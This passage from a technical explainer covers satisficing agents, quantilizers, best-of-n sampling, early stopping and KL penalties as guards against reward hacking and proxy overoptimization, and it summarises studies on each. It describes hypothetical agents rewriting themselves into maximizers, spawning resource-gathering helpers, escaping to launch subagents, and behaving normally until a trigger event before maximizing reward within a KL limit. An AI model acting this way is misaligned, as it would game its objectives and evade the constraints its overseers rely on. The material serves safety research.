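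- A *threshold agent* calculates the expected utility of each option, where utility measures how well an outcome meets the agent's goal. It treats all options at or above the level as equally acceptable.
- A *capped maximizer* gets no extra utility for results beyond a cap. It picks the option with the highest expected utility under that cap.

Suppose an agent has to make ten paperclips and can choose among four plans. The stopping search and the threshold agent both use an aspiration level of nine expected clips, and the capped maximizer counts at most ten clips.

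| Plan | Possible results | Expected clips | Expected clips, counting at most ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend some wire | 90% chance of ten, otherwise none | 9 | 9 |
| Bend wire and inspect the clips | 99% chance of ten, otherwise none | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Build a factory | 99.99% chance of a million, otherwise none | 999,900 | 9.999 |
| Gamble | One-in-a-million chance of 100 million, otherwise none | 100 | 0.00001 |

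The capped maximizer builds the factory because that plan has the smallest chance of producing no clips, even though the extra clips are worth nothing to it. The threshold agent may choose any of the four plans, even the gamble, which almost always fails. The stopping search takes whichever plan it examines first, so it bends some wire if it starts with simple plans.

The threshold agent applies its limit after averaging over possible outcomes, while the capped maximizer applies it to each outcome before averaging. A reader made this point in the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. With a limit of nine clips, the threshold agent scores a gamble as min(E[clips], 9) and the capped maximizer scores it as E[min(clips, 9)], where E is the expected value. A 10^−100 chance of 10^101 clips has an expected value of ten clips,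 so the threshold agent accepts it, but the capped maximizer values it at almost nothing.

### Turning into a maximizer

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to change its own code can easily reach its target level of utility by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer of some utility U always makes the choice with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so expected U is at least as high if the agent is a maximizer. If reaching the target takes a complicated strategy, the satisficer may find it simpler to rewrite itself as a maximizer and leave the strategy to its new version. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers find a very good way to forbid this kind of rewriting.

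A reader called BruceyB supplied a case in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a level of nine paperclips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. Sally would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her level. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for ten, and her expected total would rise to nine.

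However, Sally could also reach nine by choosing a whole strategy in advance and sticking to it. Armstrong accepted this but concluded that a satisficer choosing among whole strategies would often act like a maximizer anyway. Another reader replied that this holds only if the level is hard to reach. With a level of 8.5, both of Sally's strategies would be acceptable, and she would have no reason to prefer the higher one.

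The argument is strongest against the threshold agent. If a maximizer could reach the threshold, becoming one is always an acceptable option for this agent, and sometimes the only one. A stopping search rewrites itself as a maximizer only if it can edit its own code and examines that plan before it finds an acceptable ordinary one. The capped maximizer already maximizes, but it has no reason to remove its cap, because an uncapped version might give up ten nearly certain clips for a tiny chance of an enormous number.

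All three designs could still build a maximizer as a tool. One of Armstrong's readers considered this the more realistic danger. Even a satisficer banned from changing its own code might create a helper that gathers resources and keeps working after the satisficer has what it needs.

### Undefined behavior

In 2015 Armstrong argued that satisficers have a more basic problem, because their designers expect them to do the minimum required but never define "minimum". In Armstrong's example, an agent can reach its level by pressing a button within a minute to make one paperclip. It could just press the button, or it could first escape and send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. Both plans reach the level, so the agent's goal gives it no reason to prefer either. If designers want the agent to have little impact, they have to build that in separately.

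The problem of an undefined choice applies fully to the threshold agent but hardly affects the capped maximizer, whose choice is undefined only if several plans tie for the highest value. A stopping search makes a definite choice, but that choice depends on the order in which it examines plans. The order may be harmless, or it may come from something irrelevant, as with the agent from *edge instantiation* that flooded a room because one of its planning routines was saving disk space.

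The obvious way to choose among the acceptable plans is at random. The result then depends on what most of those plans have in common, which the theorems on power-seeking discussed later address, and on the distribution the agent draws from, which is the idea behind quantilizers in the next section.

### Making sure that the goal is met

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. A reasonable agent never assigns zero probability to having failed, so counting the clips again always has a higher expected utility than stopping. The AI can therefore keep acquiring resources without limit. Arbital's pink car example uses the same reasoning. Bostrom makes exceptions for an AI with a special kind of motivation system and for a goal that penalizes large effects on the world.

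The argument is about capped maximizers. Suppose such an agent has made its ten clips but gives a 1% chance to having no usable clips, and each inspection halves this chance. The first inspection is worth 0.05 clips, the next 0.025, and so on without ever reaching zero. If inspections don't reduce its utility, the agent never stops. If each one reduces its utility by the equivalent of 0.001 clips, it stops after six, because the seventh would gain only about 0.0008.

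A penalty therefore solves the problem, but only if it covers everything people care about. An agent that loses no utility by taking a city's electricity has no reason to take less. Designers can also limit the time available. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that short time horizons and easily fulfilled goals make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile. A goal that counts only clips made in the next ten minutes leaves no time to benefit from a new factory, although a fast enough agent could do a lot in ten minutes.

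Once the threshold agent has a 90% chance of ten clips, its goal gives it no reason to seek more certainty, though it may go on checking. A stopping search ends when it finds a plan that passes. Both lose this advantage if designers set the threshold too high. An agent that has to be 99.9999% sure of ten clips may need a great deal of equipment, whichever of the three designs it uses.

### Adding an upper limit

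In 2017 Armstrong published two posts about the *doubly bounded satisficer*, a design that rules out maximizing. This agent, introduced in *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, has to keep its expected utility between a lower bound q and an upper bound r. It generally won't turn itself into a maximizer of the same utility, since the maximizer's expected utility might exceed r.

The companion post, *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, explains why the upper bound matters. If an ordinary satisficer may follow some policy, it may also follow any policy with a higher expected utility, so maximizing is acceptable whenever any policy is. With an upper bound, maximizing may be unacceptable even when other policies are acceptable.

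The post gives an example of a goal that no maximizer can meet. Three actions have utilities of 0, 5 and 10. Chance removes one of them, and the agent chooses between the other two. Its utility must average between 4 and 6 over the three possible pairs. The agent succeeds by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which averages 5. These preferences are circular, so no utility function would lead a maximizer to have them. Always choosing the higher utility averages 8.3, and every other consistent ranking of the actions also misses the range.

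Armstrong did not present the design as useful, and it has serious weaknesses. If the agent faces no uncertainty, it can still become a maximizer of a different utility function, which equals 1 inside the range and 0 outside. It may also have a reason to avoid information, because news about its success could push its expected utility out of the range. Most importantly, it can combine an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency. With bounds of 9 and 11 clips, the agent could have a 1 in 100,000 chance of running a factory that makes a million clips and otherwise do nothing, which gives an expected total of exactly ten. With the upper bound, maximizing is no longer guaranteed to be acceptable, but the agent can still choose extreme plans.

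### Aspiration-based agents

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of a range into a working algorithm in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The designers choose one or more quantities to track and a region in which the expected totals of those quantities must fall. If there is only one quantity, the region is an interval. For instance, an agent might have to buy a total of ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each.

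The algorithm assumes that the agent has an accurate model of its environment, with finitely many situations and no way back to an earlier one. With a single quantity, it works roughly like this:

1. Starting from the end, calculate the lowest and highest expected total that the agent can still get from each situation and after each action. This is the *feasible range*.
2. Choose an action, or a random mix of actions, that can meet the current aspiration on average.
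3. Carry out the action and observe the new situation. Move the aspiration to the same relative position in the new feasible range, and shrink the interval if it does not fit.
4. Repeat until the task ends.

SatisfIA, a research project on such agents, explains a simpler version with a shopping trip. An agent at home can walk to a market, which always works, or take a bus, which has a 2/3 chance of arriving before closing time. If the bus is late, the agent returns with nothing. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples each.

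The feasible range is 3 to 6 apples both at the market and for walking, and two-thirds of that, 2 to 4, for the bus. Suppose the agent aspires to an expected total of 2.5 to 3.5 apples and takes the bus. The midpoint of this aspiration is 3, which is halfway between 2 and 4. The midpoint of the market's range is 4.5, so the aspiration at the market becomes 4 to 5, which keeps the same width. If the bus is late, the only feasible total is 0, so the aspiration shrinks to 0.

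At the market, the agent buys two packs with probability p, so it expects 3 + 3p apples. Any p from 1/3 to 2/3 gives an expected 4 to 5 apples. Averaged over both cases, the expected total is between 2/3 × 4 and 2/3 × 5, or about 2.7 to 3.3 apples, which is within the original aspiration.

Dima and colleagues prove that if the chosen region is reachable at the start, every aspiration along the way remains feasible and the expected total ends up in that region. Preparation time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations.

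#### An expected total is not a probability of success

With p = 1/2, the agent in the example is equally likely to bring home zero, three or six apples. It averages three apples per trip but brings home exactly three only a third of the time. An agent that maximizes the chance of bringing home exactly three would walk and buy one pack, which succeeds every time.

Maximizing the chance of success looks better in a shop this small, but it causes problems when success can't be certain. If the market sometimes runs out of apples, an agent that maximizes its chance of success benefits from anything that makes a shortage slightly less likely, so Bostrom's argument applies. An agent that aims at an expected total can include the risk of a shortage in its average and still meet its goal exactly.

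SatisfIA's method can also aim for a set probability of success. The designers give one point for an acceptable ending and none for any other, then ask for an expected total of 0.95. The agent aims for exactly a 95% chance of success, so a 99.99% chance would miss the target.

The weakness is that very different outcomes can average out to the target. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that must return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level. A crude algorithm could choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the expected temperature correct. Armstrong's doubly bounded design has the same flaw.

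The algorithm therefore looks for intermediate actions. Usually very few policies maximize a quantity, but many achieve a given average, so the designers can add safety criteria for choosing among them. These can include how much the policies vary or how much they change the environment. A preference for low variation would lead the shopper to walk and buy one pack. However, these criteria are heuristics, and the proof covers only the expected totals.

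SatisfIA also assumes that engineers write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from the model of the world. This rules out agents that consist of a single trained neural network, so the guarantee does not apply to today's language-model agents.

### Early stopping

Stopping training before the proxy reaches its maximum is also a form of satisficing. In the lever example, the true objective peaked after 35 of 100 updates, but finding that point required measuring the true objective. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that needs only the proxy and an upper limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

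A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting less. These frequencies form a point in a space with many dimensions. The total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space, and the difference between the proxy and the true objective is the angle between their directions. At 0° they rank all policies the same way, and at 180° they rank them in opposite order. The designers have to supply an upper limit θ on this angle.

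Training first moves straight in the direction of the proxy. It soon reaches a boundary, because no action can have a frequency below zero, and continues along the boundary at some angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true objective may lie up to θ away on the other side, so its angle to the movement is at most φ + θ. As long as this sum is below 90°, every true objective within the limit is still rising. This condition is the same as

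cos φ > sin θ.

The left side is easy to measure because it is the proxy's current gain per unit of distance divided by its initial gain per unit of distance. The rule stops training once this fraction falls below sin θ, which is half the initial rate if θ is 30° and 87% of it if θ is 60°. The rule therefore sets a minimum rate of improvement for the proxy but no target value.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that no true objective within the limit decreases before the stopping point. If the proxy's rate of gain declines steadily, the policy at the stopping point also has the best worst-case result of any policy reached during training.

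They tested the rule on small artificial problems, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with pairs of reward functions at various angles. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without early stopping, and in none with it.

On average, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as a single possible objective would start to fall, even though nearly all the others would keep rising. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true objective. A team would accept such losses only if a decline in the true objective would be very harmful.

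The result also depends on θ, the angle between the two reward functions. Karwowski and colleagues constructed both functions, so they knew the angle. In practice, a team would have to estimate it, for example by having experts judge a sample of behavior. If the estimate is too high, training stops earlier than necessary but the guarantee still holds. If it is too low, training may stop too late, and the result can be as bad as with no early stopping.

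#### Later work on language models

*EvalStop* (2026) applies early stopping to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model. It tracks the language model's scores on separate evaluations and stops the run when they indicate that training is exploiting the reward model. In simulations, 98% of the runs it flagged were overoptimized, and it flagged only 1.5% of healthy runs. Stopping every run at a fixed point caused far more false alarms, and waiting for the training loss to level off caught only half as many bad runs. *EvalStop* would still miss an exploit that also raises the evaluation scores.

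Teams can also stop, improve the proxy and continue. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied this in simulations where a second reward model stood in for the true objective. Overoptimization shrank from round to round as the retrained reward model became more accurate, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most robust approach. This gives up some flexibility but prevents the policy from drifting further from the original model over successive rounds.

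### Who sets the level, and how high

None of these designs determines its own aspiration level. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi suggest basing it on need or on knowledge of the environment. An animal that has to find food about once every two days might use a 50% success rate as its aspiration level. The designers or users of an AI system have to choose the level themselves, and they may not know what is achievable.

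The choice of aspiration level can turn a satisficer into a maximizer. In the shopping example, if the aspiration is exactly six apples, the only acceptable policy is to walk and buy two packs. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi make the same point about repeated choices, where satisficing is equivalent to optimizing if the aspiration level is between the average rewards of the best and second-best options.

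They also study a rule in which the level affects how adventurous the agent is. It gives each option the value

n(E − R),

where n is how often the agent has tried the option, E is its average reward so far and R is the aspiration level. The agent always picks the option with the highest value. Suppose one option has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and another 0.6 over two. With a level of 0.3, the values are 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent stays with the familiar option. With a level of 0.7, they are −2.1 and −0.2, so it switches to the less tested one. If some option really is above the level, the agent eventually settles on such options for good.

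If no option is good enough, a satisficing agent never settles on one. Shinriki and colleagues simulated this with eight options that paid out with different probabilities. They set the "good enough" level at 1.0, which only an option that always paid out could reach. The agent's losses relative to the best option grew in proportion to the number of trials. With the same level and just two options, which pay out 90% and 50% of the time, the agent would keep choosing the worse one about one time in six. Lowering the level as evidence came in reduced the losses, though without a proven guarantee. The more important effect for safety is that an unreachable level keeps sending the agent to the options it has tested least.

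A keep-the-best rule raises the level that counts as good enough after each success. A loop that has made ten paperclips has to make at least eleven next time. It satisfices in every round, but there is no level at which it is finished.

Stopping at good enough matters most when the proxy has an exploit. Suppose genuine solutions score at most 90 and an exploit scores 100. One candidate in 20 is a genuine solution scoring at least 85, and one in 1,000 is the exploit. A search that stops at the first score of 85 or more ends with the exploit about 2% of the time. A keep-the-best loop that tries 5,000 candidates ends with it more than 99% of the time.

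A fixed level only delays the failure, because the 2% would rise to 50% if the proposer found the exploit as often as a genuine solution. Setting the level too high is worse. At a level of 95, the stopping search rejects every genuine solution and can end only with the exploit. To choose a safe level, designers need to know roughly how well a genuine solution can score, and on a new problem they often don't.

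## Staying close to trusted behavior: quantilizers, best-of-n and KL penalties

A satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable plans is only as safe as the distribution it draws from. A *quantilizer* makes this distribution an explicit part of the design. It starts with a distribution of actions that the designers trust and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the trusted distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The agent would then behave like something between a human and a maximizer.

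### Why a quantilizer limits harm

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. A quantilizer works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by expected score.
2. Keep the highest-scoring actions, up to a total probability of q under D.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to D.

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the trusted distribution D. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions with nonzero probability under D.

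The probabilities of the kept actions have to add up to 1 instead of q, so the quantilizer divides each of them by q. All other actions get a probability of zero. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks action a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

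Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ D(a)·c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The proof makes no assumptions about the score, so the bound holds however flawed the proxy is. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful.

Suppose one trusted action in 10,000 is a disaster, and the proxy gives it the highest score. A maximizer picks the disaster every time. A quantilizer picks it 1% of the time if q is 1%, and 0.1% if q is 10%.

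Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm has a higher expected score. If a strategy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as D does, and all the harm came from that action, the strategy would break the limit. A strategy that stays within the limit for every possible kind of harm must therefore cap each action at 1/q times its probability under D. It gets the highest expected score by giving the top actions as much probability as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

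### Hidden benefits and hidden harms

The bound only limits the quantilizer's harm relative to the trusted distribution's harm, so it gives little assurance if the trusted distribution performs well because of benefits that the proxy misses. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the proxy score and a hidden remainder. If the remainder is never positive and averages −k under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. If the remainder can be positive without limit, there is no guarantee.

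For example, suppose 1% of trusted actions have a hidden effect of −100 and another 1% have a hidden effect of +100. The average is zero, so the distribution looks safe. If the harmful actions score highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks only those and loses 100 every time.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments by ranking human demonstrations by their proxy score and training a network to imitate the best ones. In one environment, a one-legged hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, while the true objective was to stay upright and move ahead. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than such agents on the true objective in all three environments, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball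 game that was the only environment where the theorem applied, so the theory did not predict where the method would work best.

### Best of n independent samples

*Best-of-n* sampling is a simpler way to stay close to trusted behavior. It draws n actions from the trusted distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. For a language model, this means generating n answers and returning the one a reward model rates highest.

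Best-of-n can choose an action a only if a is among the n samples drawn from the trusted distribution D, which happens with probability at most n·D(a). No action is therefore more than n times as likely as under D, and the expected harm is at most n times as high. If an action sampled from D has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, best-of-n with n = 100 has at most a 1% chance.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n selects a given action, assuming that no two actions have the same score. The probability is F^n − G^n, where F is the probability that a sample scores no higher than the action and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. For a disastrous action with the top score, this is 1 − 0.9999^100, or 0.995%, so the simple bound is almost exact in the worst case.

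A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap as best-of-n, but its choices rank higher on average. With n = 100, the quantilizer's average choice is at the 99.5th percentile of the distribution. The average for best-of-n is the 99th percentile, and 37% of the time it picks an action outside the top 1%. An agent can approximate a quantilizer more closely by drawing 10,000 samples and choosing at random among the best 100. The expected number of copies of an action a is then 10,000·D(a), and each copy has at most a 1% chance of being chosen, so the cap is again 100.

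### Independent and cumulative search

The best-of-n bound requires every candidate to come from the trusted distribution. It also covers a keep-the-best loop with independent proposals from that distribution, because testing candidates one at a time against the best so far selects the same candidate as comparing all n at the end.

In loops like Karpathy's, however, the agent edits the current winner. Only the starting version comes from a distribution that anyone has reason to trust. Every later proposal depends on what has scored well so far, so the proof doesn't apply, and the risk can be far higher for the same number of proposals.

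Suppose a behavior consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, the trusted distribution makes each choice by a coin flip, and one particular combination is an exploit. Each choice that matches the exploit adds one point to the score. A random behavior has about a one-in-a-million chance of being the exploit, so the best of 100 independent samples is the exploit at most 0.01% of the time. Now suppose a search starts from one random behavior. Each round, it picks one choice at random, reverses it, and keeps the change if the score rises. After 100 rounds, it has reached the exploit 94% of the time.

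Both searches use the same score, acceptance rule and number of proposals, and differ only in where the proposals start. As on OneMax, the cumulative search keeps each matching choice it finds, while the independent search has to find all 20 at once.

Retraining on winners has a similar effect. Research groups have trained models to imitate their own best-of-n answers, and Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers used such answers for further training. Suppose that a model learns its best-of-10 distribution perfectly, and that its developers then repeat the process with the new model. Best-of-10 from a best-of-10 distribution is the same as best-of-100 from the original. The probability of a top-scoring, one-in-10,000 disaster rises as follows:

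| Rounds of best-of-10 and retraining | Equivalent to best of | Probability of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.995% |

Every round satisfies the bound relative to the previous model, so checking rounds individually would not reveal the drift. Trust-region methods allow the same drift because they also measure each step from the latest policy.

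*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning depart from the initial language model at different rates. Best-of-n searches close to the initial model, and its KL divergence from that model grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

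A loop can keep the bound if it always draws from the original distribution and never shows the proposer what has won before. But the bound applies to good solutions too. If a useful program needs 20 separate improvements, an independent search is as unlikely to find it as it is to find the exploit. Cumulative search is more efficient because it builds on earlier winners, but this also removes the bound.

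### Many decisions in a row

Even with independent samples, the bound covers only one decision. If each decision causes its own harm and the harms add up, the total is still at most n times the trusted policy's total, but that can be a lot. If the trusted policy has a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster per decision, it causes 0.1 disasters on average over 1,000 decisions, and best-of-100 can cause up to 10 on average.

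Best-of-n can increase the risk of harm much more when the harm depends on a combination of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, each of which the trusted policy takes 1% of the time. The trusted policy completes the sequence with probability 10^−20. If all ten actions score highest, best-of-100 takes each of them 63% of the time and completes the sequence about 1% of the time. This makes the sequence about 10^18 times as likely, even though no single action becomes more than 100 times as likely.

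MIRI mentions repeated games as a setting where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. One solution is to draw whole sequences of actions from the trusted policy and keep the best of those, which restores the original factor but leaves far less room for improvement at each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to environments with finitely many situations and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than maximizing. However, it assumes that the unknown harm is a penalty added to the reward at each step. A harm that arises only from a long pattern of actions fits this form only if the description of each situation includes enough of the past.

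### The KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, designers usually keep a policy near a trusted one by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Training then maximizes

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, π is the policy in training, π_ref is the fixed reference policy and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the one used in TRPO with the two policies swapped, so it averages over answers drawn from π. As Beirami and colleagues note, the best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). With β = 1, an answer that scores 5 points more than another, and was equally likely at the start, ends up about 148 times as likely.

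The penalty is the same whether or not the higher score is deserved. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that if two samples are equally likely under the reference, the proxy alone determines which one the trained model is more likely to produce, so the model will favor the worse sample if the proxy scores it higher.

For best-of-n, researchers long used a standard formula for the KL divergence from the reference:

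KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit on the divergence. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so unlikely that the n samples hardly ever include the same one twice.

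A limit on KL divergence is much weaker than a cap on each action. If the reference policy takes a disastrous action one time in 10,000, best-of-100 takes it at most 1% of the time and has a divergence of at most 3.6. Another policy with the same divergence could take that action 47% of the time, because KL divergence is an average and a policy can use the whole allowance to make one action more likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training with automatic checks of answers, explains that the KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The penalty keeps exploits rare only if the reference policy rarely uses them and the permitted divergence is small. With a divergence of 0.01, the probability of the disastrous action would stay below 0.4%.

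Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as meant to prevent reward hacking, and cites the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo among those who left it out.

### Reward-model overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how the true score changes as a policy moves away from its reference. Because human ratings would have been too expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. This "gold model" labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3-family language models against the proxies, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

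The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the method and the proxy model, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. By this formula, the gold score peaks at some divergence and loses its entire gain by four times that divergence. If the score peaked at n = 11, best-of-n would do no better than a single sample by about n = 1,000.

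Larger proxy models and more data made the decline less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of any size were barely better than chance. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger one didn't exploit the proxy more.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty delays overoptimization by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point, but doesn't make the policy rely less on the proxy's errors.

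Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimization. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning even reached a higher peak. Cumulative search is therefore not necessarily worse at a given proxy score, but it is dangerous because it can reach scores that independent sampling hardly ever would.

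### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a small KL divergence guarantees real improvement depends on the tail of the proxy's errors, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. If the errors have a heavy tail, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the reference and no real improvement.

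Suppose the reference policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t², for any t of at least 1. Errors above a million then occur once in 10^12 answers. Another policy might produce them once in 10,000 answers, which is 100 million times as often, and otherwise behave exactly like the reference. Its average proxy reward would be higher by at least 100, but its KL divergence from the reference would be only about 0.0017, so the penalty for making such extreme actions more likely would be close to zero.

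This cannot happen with light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, because a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of the true utility, and the utility has a light tail but no upper bound, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit.

Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a search that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among all actions whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected utility back to the trusted distribution's average. A quantilizer with a very small q would then have a high proxy score but do no better on average than a randomly chosen trusted action. Its limit on harm would still hold, but would become looser as q shrinks.

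The researchers examined open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring text found only modest rewards, and the sequences were so improbable that a policy using the best one 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13. These results suggest light tails, but the errors are probably not independent of quality, so the reassuring theorem doesn't fully apply. The negative theorems prove that bad policies exist but don't show that training finds them, and designers can rule out this particular failure with a bounded reward.

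### A reference that only imitates

So far, the reference policy has been one that people trust. For a language model, it is usually a network that has learned to predict what people write, which is different from a trusted policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty can fail because of this difference.

Suppose a human operator never presses a button, but a model of the operator gives a press a 1% chance because the model has too little data to rule it out. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite divergence from the human. The same problem affects quantilizers and best-of-n, which would treat pressing the button as something the operator does 1% of the time.

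The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behavior and favors short ones. One explanation is that people behave as observed until some event E happens, and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. If E has never happened, the data can't contradict this explanation. If it is Δ bits longer than the ordinary explanation, the imitator gives it at least 2^−Δ times the ordinary one's weight. An agent can therefore behave normally until E happens and then maximize reward, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits.

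The total doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, so if Δ is 50 bits, an agent that goes on to take a million actions uses an average of 0.00005 bits per action. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

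Real language models only resemble this imitator, so the researchers also ran an experiment with the open model Mixtral-8x7B. The model tended not to rule out simple behaviors, and an agent trained with a KL penalty toward it exploited this. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. A limit of 1% on total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, would let an agent do something 1% of the time that the reference never does, which a KL penalty would forbid. They propose an imitator that asks a human for help when it is uncertain. Its exact form is also impossible to compute in practice, so they could not test it.

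### Best-of-n in 2025 and 2026

Later studies have looked for ways to get the benefit of more samples without the decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that as selection gets stronger, the true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Because there is at most one turning point, a team that can measure the true reward can search efficiently for the best selection strength. A team without such measurements can't tell from the proxy score which of the four cases applies.

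Another approach is to distrust high scores for unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose and then fell as ordinary best-of-n drew more samples. Lowering each answer's score by an estimate of how unfamiliar the answer was let accuracy keep improving. This helps if exploits look unusual, but an exploit that resembles an ordinary answer would receive little or no penalty.

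In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n on a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Every five time steps, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. A second simulation predicted each movement's outcome and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately made this second simulation inaccurate, for example by making the arm respond too strongly to commands.

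Over all 60 tasks, choosing among 75 movements instead of taking the first one raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% with flawed predictions and to 49.8% with accurate ones. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with flawed predictions and to 4.5% with accurate ones. Considering more movements helped on average despite the prediction errors, but it did harm on some tasks. In the hardest tasks near simulated people, with an overly responsive arm, safe completion dropped from 82% to 70% when the number of candidate movements rose from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues selected these examples because the effect was strong, and this one covers only 50 attempts per setting.

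Another rule excludes every movement with a predicted violation. In the same set of situations, it chose 95 movements that were actually unsafe when selecting from 5 candidates and 161 when selecting from 75. A safety filter can't catch these cases if it uses the same wrong predictions. An attempt can include up to 40 choices of movement, so the risk accumulates.

Choosing movements at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, worked slightly better than always choosing the top-scoring one. For an arm that responded too weakly, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The best amount of randomness depended on the type of error, so a team would need to know something about the errors in its system to choose that amount.

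### Golden Handcuffs

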